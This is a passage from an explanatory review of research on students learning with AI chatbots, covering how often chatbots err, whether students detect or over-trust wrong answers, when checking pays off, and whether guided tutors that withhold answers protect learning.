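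Students could rate each of ChatGPT's replies as good, neutral or bad. They rated 47% as good, while two physicists judged only about 22% to be correct. The researchers write in their summary that students mistook nearly half of the ChatGPT-assisted solutions for correct ones, and elsewhere they put this at over half of all the answers. Neither figure fits the ratings, because students rated only 47% of the replies as good and some of those were correct. The paper's other numbers imply that students rated somewhat more than a third of the wrong replies as good. They did the same for 91% of the correct replies, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because most of the replies were wrong, around six in ten of those they rated as good were wrong.

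The ChatGPT group averaged 1.04 points out of 12 and the Google group 1.83. The difference is statistically significant but hard to interpret because both groups scored very low, and Krupp and colleagues concede that the problems may have been too difficult. They also recruited the groups separately. Most of the Google users took part online, while all the ChatGPT users came in person.

*From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block* (Kim and Moon, 2024) reports a larger, randomized experiment. In autumn 2023, 349 students at two South Korean universities did a reading and writing task, plus either a mathematics task or one on computational thinking, such as completing a flowchart. About half had ChatGPT, and the others could use the internet without it. The ChatGPT group scored lower in mathematics, by a margin that chance would produce only about twice in a thousand experiments. Average scores on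 the other two tasks didn't differ significantly.

Kim and Moon think that students weak in mathematics couldn't tell ChatGPT's wrong answers from its right ones. They show a reply that takes the correct steps in the correct order but ends with a wrong result. When they asked the same question again that day, the result was right. This explanation is plausible, but they present no data on which wrong answers students copied. They had also told the ChatGPT group to use it actively, so some students may have asked it about problems they would normally have solved by hand.

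### How much does better accuracy help?

These results are a poor guide to how often students encounter errors today. Even in the GPT-3.5 period, a simple technique removed many of them. The Hechinger Report describes a study by Pardos and Bhandari in which ChatGPT got 47% of intermediate algebra problems and 29% of statistics problems wrong. They then asked it each question repeatedly and kept the most common answer, which works because random errors seldom repeat. The error rate fell to 2% in algebra and 13% in statistics.

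Newer models need less of this help. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), on beginner assignments in Python and game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. All did very well in Python and on the easy game theory questions. On the harder game theory questions, older models made many errors and newer ones fewer.

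In the statistics experiment, encountering an error lowered learners' scores on the practice problems by about 35 points. By a rough calculation, a chatbot that gave wrong explanations on 29% of topics would lower scores by an average of about 10 points across all topics (0.29 × 35), while one that did so on 2% of topics would lower them by 0.7 points.

This calculation assumes that learners check equally carefully in both cases. They may check less as errors become rarer, but they caught so few errors in the experiment that this would make little difference. Suppose that the 15% who reported an error lost nothing. The others then lost an average of about 41 points (35 ÷ 0.85), so if nobody caught any errors, the average loss from an error would rise only from 35 points to 41. The harm from accepted errors therefore depends much more on how accurate the model is than on how carefully students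 check, at least among beginners.

Accuracy still depends on the material. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard tests of physics concepts, asking each question 100 times. It was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. The model could reply only with a single letter, and more recent models probably read such images better. On two of the mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who asked again to check would only have become more confident in the wrong answer.

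### Do students trust chatbots too little?

Deutsch and Oca then asked 38 engineering students to judge four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two right and two wrong, each with a brief justification. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (8%). They more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting a right solution in 16 of 76 (21%).

This result is almost the reverse of the one for the statistics chatbot, and differences between the two situations explain much of the contrast. The engineering students had taken or were taking a course in the subject, while the statistics learners were new to the material. Judging the solutions was also the engineering students' only task. Just beforehand, they had answered a survey question about how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations, which strongly hinted that some solutions would be wrong. The experiment suggests that students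 can recognise errors in familiar material when they look for them. It doesn't show that they look for errors while doing homework, and two wrong solutions are too few to represent the errors that chatbots make.

In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), Zheng, Hao and colleagues studied a more natural situation and also found no general overreliance. In autumn 2023, students in study sessions at an American university used GPT-4 for half an hour instead of their usual human helpers. The researchers analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students asked for help with quiz questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. GPT-4o labelled whether the advice was correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants graded the students' final answers.

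| GPT-4's advice | Followed, right answer | Followed, wrong answer | Ignored, right answer | Ignored, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but not relevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Students ignored correct and relevant advice and got the question wrong in 46 conversations, while they followed wrong advice and got it wrong in only 13. (A note in the paper also gives 46 as the number who followed correct but irrelevant advice and got the question wrong, but the counts add up to the total of 315 only if that number is 1, as shown here.) Zheng and colleagues conclude that these students thought critically and did not over-rely on AI.

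Students ignored good advice from GPT-4 more often than they followed bad advice, but this was because they received more good advice. GPT-4 gave correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in 56. As a share of those conversations, the two failures were about equally common, at 22% and 23%. Students followed correct, relevant advice 62% of the time and wrong advice 54% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were cautious about GPT-4 in general, perhaps because ChatGPT was new to them and they were used to human helpers, but there is little sign that they could tell its good advice from its bad advice.

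Even this reading depends on unreliable labels. It is hard to believe that students who followed wrong advice ended up with the right answer slightly more often (17 of 30) than students who followed correct and relevant advice (65 of 131). GPT-4o was told to label a conversation as wrong if it found a wrong answer anywhere in it, so some students may have followed a later reply that was right. Its labels also matched human ones in only a little over 85% of a small set of test cases. Because fewer than one conversation in five contains wrong advice, a few mistaken labels can distort the results for that group.

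The most common outcome in the study was that a student followed correct, relevant advice and still gave a wrong answer, so AI errors weren't these students' main problem. One student, for example, learned the right formula relating heat to entropy but put the wrong temperature into it.

### Can wrong feedback help?

A missed error doesn't always reduce learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them solve twelve mathematics problems on three topics. One group got always-correct feedback from a language model, one got feedback that contained errors half the time, one got feedback that always contained errors, and one got no feedback. The researchers measured improvement by asking learners the same questions before and after each lesson.

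People with correct feedback improved more than people with none, but surprisingly, so did people whose feedback was always wrong. Those given wrong feedback were also more confused and spent longer on the problems than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder. This would fit older research showing that deliberately wrong worked examples can improve students' understanding when they find and correct the mistakes (discussed in Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026, *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*).

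If that is the reason, we can learn little from the result about ordinary chatbots. Someone whose feedback is wrong twelve times out of twelve soon notices a problem, whereas users of a chatbot that is usually right get no such warning. The group with errors in half of its feedback was closer to that situation and made no statistically significant gain. But with about 60 people in each group, chance may have produced some of this odd pattern. The tests before and after the lesson also used the same questions, which could have favoured people who spent longer thinking about them.

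Another possible explanation is that wrong feedback can contain a lot of correct mathematics. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues) compared people who saw only the correct answer with people who saw an explanation from a language model. Some of the explanations contained arithmetic errors and ended in a wrong answer. People who read these learned less than those who read correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer. An explanation can apparently teach a method even if it contains an arithmetic error.

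### Slips and misconceptions

Whether a missed error does lasting harm therefore depends on the kind of error. If a chatbot multiplies out the bracket wrongly in the cinema problem, Clara can catch the slip by checking the answer against the takings. Even if she doesn't, the solution still shows her the useful step of writing the number of children as 120 − a.

Now suppose she is studying statistics, and a chatbot tells her that a 95% confidence interval for the average height of students is a range that contains 95% of students' heights. This is wrong, because the interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual heights. But it sounds reasonable, and her calculations won't reveal the error, so she can calculate every interval correctly and still misinterpret them all in her homework and in the exam.

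A misconception like this does more damage than a slip because it affects every later problem of the same type. It also most harms conscientious students, who may learn the wrong idea thoroughly because they study the solution closely, as they should with a worked example. Students who copy the solution without reading it won't learn the wrong idea. The planted errors in the statistics experiment were factual errors about the topic itself, which may be why they lowered scores so much.

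Students are also least likely to correct errors on hard material. Yi and colleagues found this in an experiment with 318 Chinese university students, about two thirds of whom could use GPT-4o while learning Python or game theory. When GPT-4o gave a wrong answer in game theory, students often corrected it on easy questions but much less often on medium and hard ones. Most of the corrections on easy questions matched a right answer that GPT-4o gave later. Students hardly ever corrected an error on a hard question by themselves. In Python, GPT-4o was right so often that the researchers couldn't study corrections.

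One of the game theory students changed a right answer to a wrong one that GPT-4o suggested. Yi and colleagues give this as an illustration and don't report how often it happened. Unlike someone who copies a wrong answer to a problem they can't solve, this student would have done better without the chatbot.

A chatbot can also mislead a student about the exercise itself. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who had to repair a faulty program. After several failed attempts, the chatbot replied that the program had no fault, which would mean the exercise had no solution. A beginner who believes this may stop looking for the fault.

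Chatbots that comment on students' own work can cause a similar problem by approving something wrong. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children talked to Google's Gemini while building programs in Scratch, a language in which they join coloured blocks together. The researchers classified 1,170 classroom exchanges. In 48 of them (4%), Gemini pointed to a mistake that didn't exist. In 371, it missed a real one, which is 67% of the 555 exchanges in which the child had made a mistake. In one case it told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't. In a smaller pilot, Gemini missed only 8 of 45 mistakes, so the rate may depend heavily on the tasks or the setting. A child is unlikely to notice such an error, because approval gives her no reason to look at her program again.

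Giving the model the right answers reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a practice statistics exam at the University of Munich. GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions, yet about 7% of the feedback contained errors, an average of two to three pieces for each of the 70 students. The errors ranged from small technical inaccuracies to misleading explanations of concepts. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a first-year student as an error, so a stricter definition would give a lower figure.

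In the Turkish trial, neither wrong methods nor slips had a clear effect on exam scores, which makes it a partial exception to the idea that wrong methods do more harm. Wrong methods might have done little harm there because the teacher had explained the right method just before the students practised, and because many students seem to have copied the chatbot's solutions without reading them. A student who uses a chatbot to learn a topic for the first time has no earlier explanation to fall back on.

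## What makes a student accept an AI answer or check it?

Checking an AI answer takes effort, and beginners benefit least from it because they are the least likely to find an error. As chatbots become more accurate, everyone has less reason to check. In one experiment, pay and immediate feedback together doubled how often adults rejected wrong answers, but the adults still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Chatbot answers worded with uncertainty can lead people to accept fewer errors. It is much less clear whether students then learn more.

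### When is checking worth the effort?

For someone who only wants the right answer, checking pays when

chance of error × chance of catching it × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

As an illustration, suppose a student would give up 30 minutes to avoid handing in a wrong answer. A novice needs 10 minutes to check a solution and catches 20% of errors. An expert, such as a student who has solved many similar problems, needs 2 minutes and catches 90%. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, checking is worth 3 minutes to the novice (0.5 × 0.2 × 30). The table gives the other cases.

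| | Value of checking, chatbot wrong 50% of the time | Value of checking, chatbot wrong 2% of the time | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3 minutes | 7 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Expert | 13.5 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 minutes |

Checking isn't worthwhile for the novice with either chatbot. The expert should check the bad chatbot but not the good one, and she should stop checking once the error rate falls below about 7%. Neither of them will then catch the few errors that a good chatbot makes.

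Some checks are quick enough to be worth doing anyway. In the cinema problem, Clara can work out that 70 adults and 50 children would pay 880 euros. If this takes 20 seconds and catches 95% of errors, it is worth 34 seconds even with the better chatbot, and a beginner can do it as well as an expert. Students have no such quick way to check a definition of a confidence interval.

The calculation also leaves out what checking teaches. A novice who goes through a solution line by line is studying a worked example, and may learn the method even if she finds no error. If that learning is worth more than 10 minutes to her, she should check the solution even if the chatbot is never wrong. But a student who cares only about her homework mark has no reason to count this benefit.

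Students don't know how often a chatbot is wrong or how many of its errors they would catch, so they decide whether to check an answer based on what they believe. A student who trusts the chatbot expects fewer errors, and one who doubts her own ability expects to catch fewer of them.

### Knowledge and trust among programming students

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) tested how such beliefs relate to what students do. They gave 50 undergraduates in computing courses 14 Python problems, each with a chatbot's recommendation. Eight recommendations were right, and six contained a deliberate error such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students could ask follow-up questions before deciding whether to accept the advice.

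Students who said beforehand that they knew more programming were better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice (a correlation of 0.37). The same was true of students who were more confident in their programming (0.33) and those who enjoyed thinking about programming problems (0.37).

Nothing Pitts and colleagues measured beforehand was significantly related to how often students followed the wrong recommendations, so their results don't establish their conclusion that knowledge protects students from wrong advice. Students who knew more rejected good advice less often (a correlation of −0.44), which may be the main reason they did better overall. But with only 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

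Some evidence suggests that AI errors mislead weaker students more. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes a study of beginners in which the stronger ones could ignore an AI tool's poor suggestions, but the suggestions led struggling students further off course. In the experiment with the statistics chatbot, the chatbot's errors also lowered practice scores more among people who knew less statistics.

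After the programming task, students who had followed more of the wrong advice trusted the chatbot more (0.44) and were more satisfied with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted suggestion increases trust and makes the student check the next one less carefully. Another possible explanation is that students who don't notice errors have no reason to lose trust. Students' general trust in AI before the task did not predict how much wrong advice they followed, which fits the second explanation better.

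Students were partly aware of their own overreliance. Those who said afterwards that they had accepted suggestions too readily had followed more of the wrong ones (0.36).

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Most of the other experiments on confidence tested adults in general rather than students doing coursework. In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch's *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They could click a button to see advice that GPT-4 had written in advance, and did so for 81% of the events. People with more confidence in AI viewed the advice more often and kept closer to its wording, while people with more confidence in their own planning did the opposite.

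The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. Only 15% of the plans written with advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of those written without it. People who asked for advice may have been worse planners, so in a second experiment the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see it. This time they removed three steps from each piece. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it.

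The advice still helped overall. In the second experiment, plans written with it covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for the others, though GPT-4 also scored the plans and may have favoured its own wording. Advice can therefore improve a piece of work while making people less likely to think of what the advice leaves out. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the screen is wrong. Most people in the first experiment missed the gap even though a notice next to the advice said "GenAI systems can make mistakes".

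Confidence in the AI did not predict whether people added the missing steps in either experiment. Self-confidence predicted it only in the second. So there is clearer evidence that trust in AI affected whether people asked for advice than that it affected how well they checked it. However, so few people added the steps that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

Seeing the advice also made people more confident in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues report that it raised their confidence in themselves too, but that effect was barely statistically significant and did not carry over to the last event, which everyone planned without help.

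Self-confidence is useful only if it is justified. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on confidence and AI, describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their ability tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, even after they stopped working with it. A student who feels sure of an answer after reading a chatbot's explanation may therefore just be repeating the confidence the chatbot expressed.

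### Long explanations

A longer explanation gives a reader more to check, but it also makes people more confident in the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults questions that language models had answered, each with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

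Participants overestimated how accurate the AI models' answers were when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their estimates further, even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects covered, so they had to judge by how the explanation read, much as a student does with a new topic.

The overestimate is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a similar number of questions at each level of model confidence, so they included many on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right, so someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, though, because the researchers varied length deliberately.

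A full solution needs detailed steps to serve as a worked example, but the same detail may make a wrong solution more convincing to students.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three main experiments with adults, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

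In the first experiment, 238 people could consult GPT-4o on each puzzle and 121 couldn't. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles solved |
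|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI available, answer right | 71% |
| AI available, answer wrong | 32% |

The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in the success rate from 46% to 32% is a better guide, although it includes puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot. If the people who consulted it were otherwise as good at the puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers cut their success rate from 46% to about 19%, which would mean it misled about six in ten of those who could have found the right answer alone. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because people who did better on a short intelligence test seemed to consult the chatbot less. Those who consulted it would therefore probably have solved fewer than 46% of the puzzles alone, and the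 same 27-point loss would be a larger share of the puzzles they could have solved.

"Surrender" is also a strong word for what Shaw and Nave measured. They count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, but some people may have thought about the puzzle and agreed with the chatbot.

People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. As in the programming study, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted the chatbot because they hadn't noticed its errors.

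The second experiment, with 485 people, gives little evidence that time pressure makes people accept more wrong answers. Some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Those with the limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often (50% of puzzles compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72% compared with 75%). They solved fewer puzzles, with or without AI, and when they rejected a wrong answer, they more often replaced it with another wrong one. A student with a deadline tonight is in a different situation, because she can choose whether to spend ten more minutes on a problem.

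In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers.

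Pay and feedback should both make checking more worthwhile, because pay raises the cost of a wrong answer and feedback shows people how often the chatbot is wrong. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Some of the improvement didn't come from checking the AI, because the pay and feedback also raised people's success without AI from 42% to 64%.

Feedback would probably help less with homework. Students often get their marks days later, and if a chatbot is right 98% of the time, feedback would mostly teach them to trust it. The participants in this experiment could see that the chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, but they still followed most of its wrong answers.

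### Chatbots that express doubt

A chatbot could save students effort by flagging which answers to check. It could base this partly on the probability that the language model assigns to its chosen answer, which is often a reasonable guide to whether that answer is right. Users don't normally see this probability.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not test whether anyone learned more.

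In 2026, Li and colleagues compared chatbot designs for learners in a science and mathematics setting, including one that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of that chatbot's wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that always sounds unsure doesn't help learners tell which replies are wrong, so they may also stop using the good ones. The researchers suggest making the uncertainty signals more credible and finding ways to keep learners engaged when they turn away from the chatbot.

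Another of their chatbots gave shorter replies. Learners became better at detecting faulty logic, perhaps because they had less text to search. But they didn't consult other sources more, which they would need to do to catch a false statement that contains no contradiction. As in the earlier statistics experiment, the researchers didn't assign people to groups purely at random.

A general warning seems to do even less. Nagashima and colleagues tested one on 252 seventh-graders at a Tokyo school practising systems of linear equations, the topic of the cinema problem. A cartoon fox gave the students hints. Some students saw a warning that the fox could make mistakes and an instruction to think critically about its guidance, while the others saw only an instruction to read its messages carefully.

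The warned students asked for more hints, about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but they made about as many errors and spent about as long on each step. They may have wanted to verify earlier hints or felt less sure of themselves, though asking the fox for more help would be an odd response to a warning about it. The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't show whether warned students would catch one. Cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test, and the researchers report no learning results.

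Even if a chatbot's confidence is accurate, students may misread the words it uses to express it. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. A student who reads that a solution is "likely" correct would then trust it too little. A percentage would avoid this problem if it were accurate.

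A chatbot's doubt about particular answers can be very useful. In the test with the Korean entrance exam, free ChatGPT marked 12 answers as unconfirmed, and only 2 of the other 34 (6%) were wrong. A student could spend most of her checking time on those 12, and by the earlier calculation even the expert would have little reason to check the rest.

### Practice in finding errors

Teachers could also train students to judge AI answers. Mahmoud recommends giving students many example answers, including some that are right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. Students would learn to check the answers with independent evidence, such as tests and documentation.

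*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor that builds checking into ordinary exercises. In one mode, the student explains in plain language what the program should do, and the chatbot writes code with deliberate, subtle mistakes for her to find. The student still does some of the work, since she has to understand the code to correct it.

There is little direct evidence on whether such practice helps students catch errors later. Older research suggests that studying deliberately wrong worked examples can improve their understanding of the subject. But students doing an error-finding exercise know there is an error to find, and the engineering students who accepted only 8% of wrong solutions also had good reason to suspect errors. By contrast, a student doing homework with an accurate chatbot may see dozens of right answers before a wrong one.

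In the earlier example, getting better at catching errors wouldn't be enough to make checking worth the novice's time. If training raised her chance of catching an error from 20% to 60%, checking a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time would still save her only 22 seconds on average. The training would also have to make checking much faster or persuade her that she learns something from it.

Another approach is to guide students through checking and gradually remove the guidance. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial of this with 480 students in 24 classes at vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. Over four weekly lessons on career decisions, some classes followed prompts to define the decision, review evidence, compare alternatives, clarify their criteria and update their choice. The prompts became shorter each week until only a brief cue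 remained. Half of the classes with prompts and half of those without used a chatbot.

The trial measured checking and unaided skill separately, which few studies do. To measure checking, it had students judge ten pieces of AI advice after the prompts were removed. Some of the advice was sound, while the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, didn't fit the person's values or lacked necessary information. To measure unaided skill, it had students work through a new career decision without AI or prompts.

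Senhao Xiong has posted no results on the trial's registry page, so it is too early to say whether the method works. He registered the trial in August 2026, after collecting the data, so outsiders can't confirm that he chose the main outcomes in advance. Among the students who had used AI, 114 of the 120 with prompts took the advice test, compared with 103 of the 120 without them, which could distort the comparison. Students also had to explain their decisions to get credit, which may favour those who had practised doing so.

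## Do chatbots that withhold the answer protect learning?

Chatbots that withhold the answer seem to protect learning, as long as students use them. In short trials, students who practised with one did about as well on unaided tests as students without AI, or better, while students with an ordinary chatbot did worse. There is much less evidence that these chatbots are better than practice without AI. In schools, many students hardly use them, and at home they can open a chatbot that gives them the answer.

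### How a guided tutor is built

Most guided tutors run on the same language models as ordinary chatbots. The main difference is the system prompt, the developer's instructions, which the model receives with every message from the student. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) publish a typical one in *Turning Errors into Successes*. It tells the model to lead the student to the answer through a series of questions, to keep each reply to two to four sentences, and not to give the answer yet.

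Khanmigo, the chatbot of the non-profit Khan Academy, follows similar rules. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases an exchange in which Khanmigo asked a student how they had got 48. The student wrote "6 x 8", and Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle.

Many developers also give the model the correct solution, so that it doesn't approve a wrong answer or object to a right one. Suppose Clara makes a mistake with the bracket in the cinema problem, gets 35 adults and asks whether this is right. A tutor with the solution can say no and tell her to multiply out the bracket again, without mentioning 70.

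Models easily reveal too much when they are meant to withhold the answer. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, built a tutor for fractions and found that the model tended to give complete answers nobody had asked for. They revised the prompt until the tutor handled 55 test messages correctly three times in a row. The final version lets the tutor write "redo the subtraction" but not "the subtraction gives 9/20".

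Some chatbot tutors require an attempt before they help. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the chat opened only after a participant had submitted an equation. One problem was about a dog daycare with 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, where one side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor started from that error by asking what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y = 500. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant left out the whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up all of that side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

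Developers also have to decide whether and when to release the answer. Asher and colleagues' tutor gave it after six replies. A participant still writing x + 2y = 500 would then read that the full perimeter is 2x + 2y and that the gate saves 10 feet. Maier and colleagues' tutor gave the answer to anyone who explicitly asked. Someone who wrote "help" got the next step in words, while someone who asked it to solve the problem got the answer and two short lines of working.

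Khanmigo doesn't give the answer. When a student replied "idk" to a question about clocks, it prompted them to look at the short hand and say which number it pointed to. The student then wrote "whats the answer". Another student demanded the answer, arguing that there was no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong.

Each rule has a drawback, which is another example of the assistance dilemma. A student who knows that the chatbot gives the answer after six replies can type anything six times, much as students using the geometry tutor clicked through to the last hint. A student who can't follow the hints stays stuck if the chatbot never gives the answer.

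### Does guidance remove the harm?

The best evidence comes from the Turkish and Chinese trials described earlier, in which students with a guided tutor avoided the loss found with an ordinary chatbot. In Turkey, GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions, which may explain part of its advantage. The Chinese tutor seems to have differed from standard ChatGPT only in its instructions, which suggests that guidance alone helps.

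This evidence is fairly strong for a few practice sessions in which students can use only the chatbot they were assigned. Neither trial shows whether guidance still protects students over a year of homework.

In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained students at the University of Tehran instead of restricting the chatbot. They divided 50 engineering students on a four-week summer statistics course into three groups with similar early scores. One group practised without AI, and another could use GPT-4o mini freely. The third had the same chatbot but first learned how to ask it for reasoning and for one step at a time. All the students took the quizzes without help, and also a final exam without help two weeks after the last quiz. The table shows average scores out of 100.

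| Group | Last practice assignment | Last quiz (no AI) | Final exam (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52 | 50 | 56 |
| Unrestricted AI | 66 | 57 | 56 |
| AI with training | 52 | 73 | 70 |

The students with unrestricted AI did best on the last practice assignment, while the trained students did best on both unaided tests. But the evidence is weak. Amanlou and colleagues did not assign students to groups at random, and only 37 students remained after they excluded those who missed two or more weeks. The differences on the final exam could be due to chance.

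After reading the chats, the researchers also moved two untrained students who had asked for hints into the trained group, and two trained students who had not followed the rules into the unrestricted group. The table therefore compares students who behaved differently, and some of them may have done better in the exam whichever chatbot they used. With about 12 students in each group, moving two can change an average by several points. The students with unrestricted AI also did no worse in the exam than those without AI, so there was no visible harm for the training to prevent.

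The training did change what students asked for. Before anyone changed groups, trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules for good use, while untrained students followed 2.4.

### Does guidance beat ordinary practice?

The evidence for this stronger claim is mixed. Students who used GPT Tutor learned no more than students with a textbook, but the Chinese students who used the guided version scored 9 points higher than those with a search engine. Other trials also found gains, but most compared the tutor with something other than ordinary practice or gave its users more time.

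Asher and colleagues' experiment is the clearest test of withholding the answer after a mistake. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't set up an equation for a fence along a river, and gave them three practice problems like the one about the dog daycare. After everyone tried each problem, one group saw only the correct equation, and a second saw it with a standard explanation. A third also got a language model's explanation of their own mistake, and a fourth worked with the tutor. Everyone then took a test without help.

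| After each attempt | Questions like those practised | Hardest question | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Standard and personal explanation | 42% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Tutor's questions | 54% | 42% | 13.3 |

The tutor led people to the right equation after 64% of their mistakes. On questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 SD higher than the two groups with explanations. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. They had no advantage on the hardest question, which combined several features, or on a question like the one about the river.

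The tutor group also spent about 6 minutes longer on practice. The other groups needed a little over 2 minutes per problem, so they could have done two or three more problems in that time, which might have helped them just as much. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a comparison with equal time. They had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning and would feel more burdensome, but its users found the session less frustrating and more interesting than the groups with explanations did.

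All four groups attempted the problem before getting any help, so the experiment compares kinds of help after a real attempt. It doesn't show that a tutor's questions are better than taking a full solution at the start, as Clara did. People who used the tutor scored 13 points higher on questions like those they had practised than people who saw only the correct equation, but took about twice as long.

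### Better homework, same exams

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, tested guidance over a longer period, in an American university course on mathematical proofs. Students got a chatbot that asked questions and gave partial hints. They also got a tool without chat that commented on proofs they had already written and highlighted the weak passages. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 155 students to get access to both tools after the first midterm exam and the rest to get access after the second.

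While only the first group had the tools, it scored 2.7 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, it scored 2.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the reported results gives a plausible range of about 5 points worse to 1 point better, so a substantial benefit is unlikely.

The course let students use any outside help on homework, so some students in the comparison group may have used ordinary ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows what these tools added to whatever help students were already using, and they seem to have added little or nothing to exam performance.

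Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm, even after adjusting for their earlier results. Use of the tool that commented on written proofs showed no such link. Chen and colleagues suggest that a tool is safer if students have to write something first. This is plausible, but weaker and less confident students used both tools more, and nobody assigned students to one tool or the other. In 80 randomly chosen conversations, the chatbot never broke its rule against giving the answer, although some students pressed it to.

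### Tutors compared with teachers

The most impressive result for a guided tutor comes from a physics course at Harvard. As Oreopoulos and Low describe it, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave each student one lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. In tests straight after the lessons, students had gained roughly twice as much from the tutor as from the class. The comparison is demanding because active learning is usually considered a good way to teach. But the tutor replaced a lesson, so the trial doesn't show whether a similar tutor would improve on an hour of homework. The immediate tests also can't show whether the gain would last.

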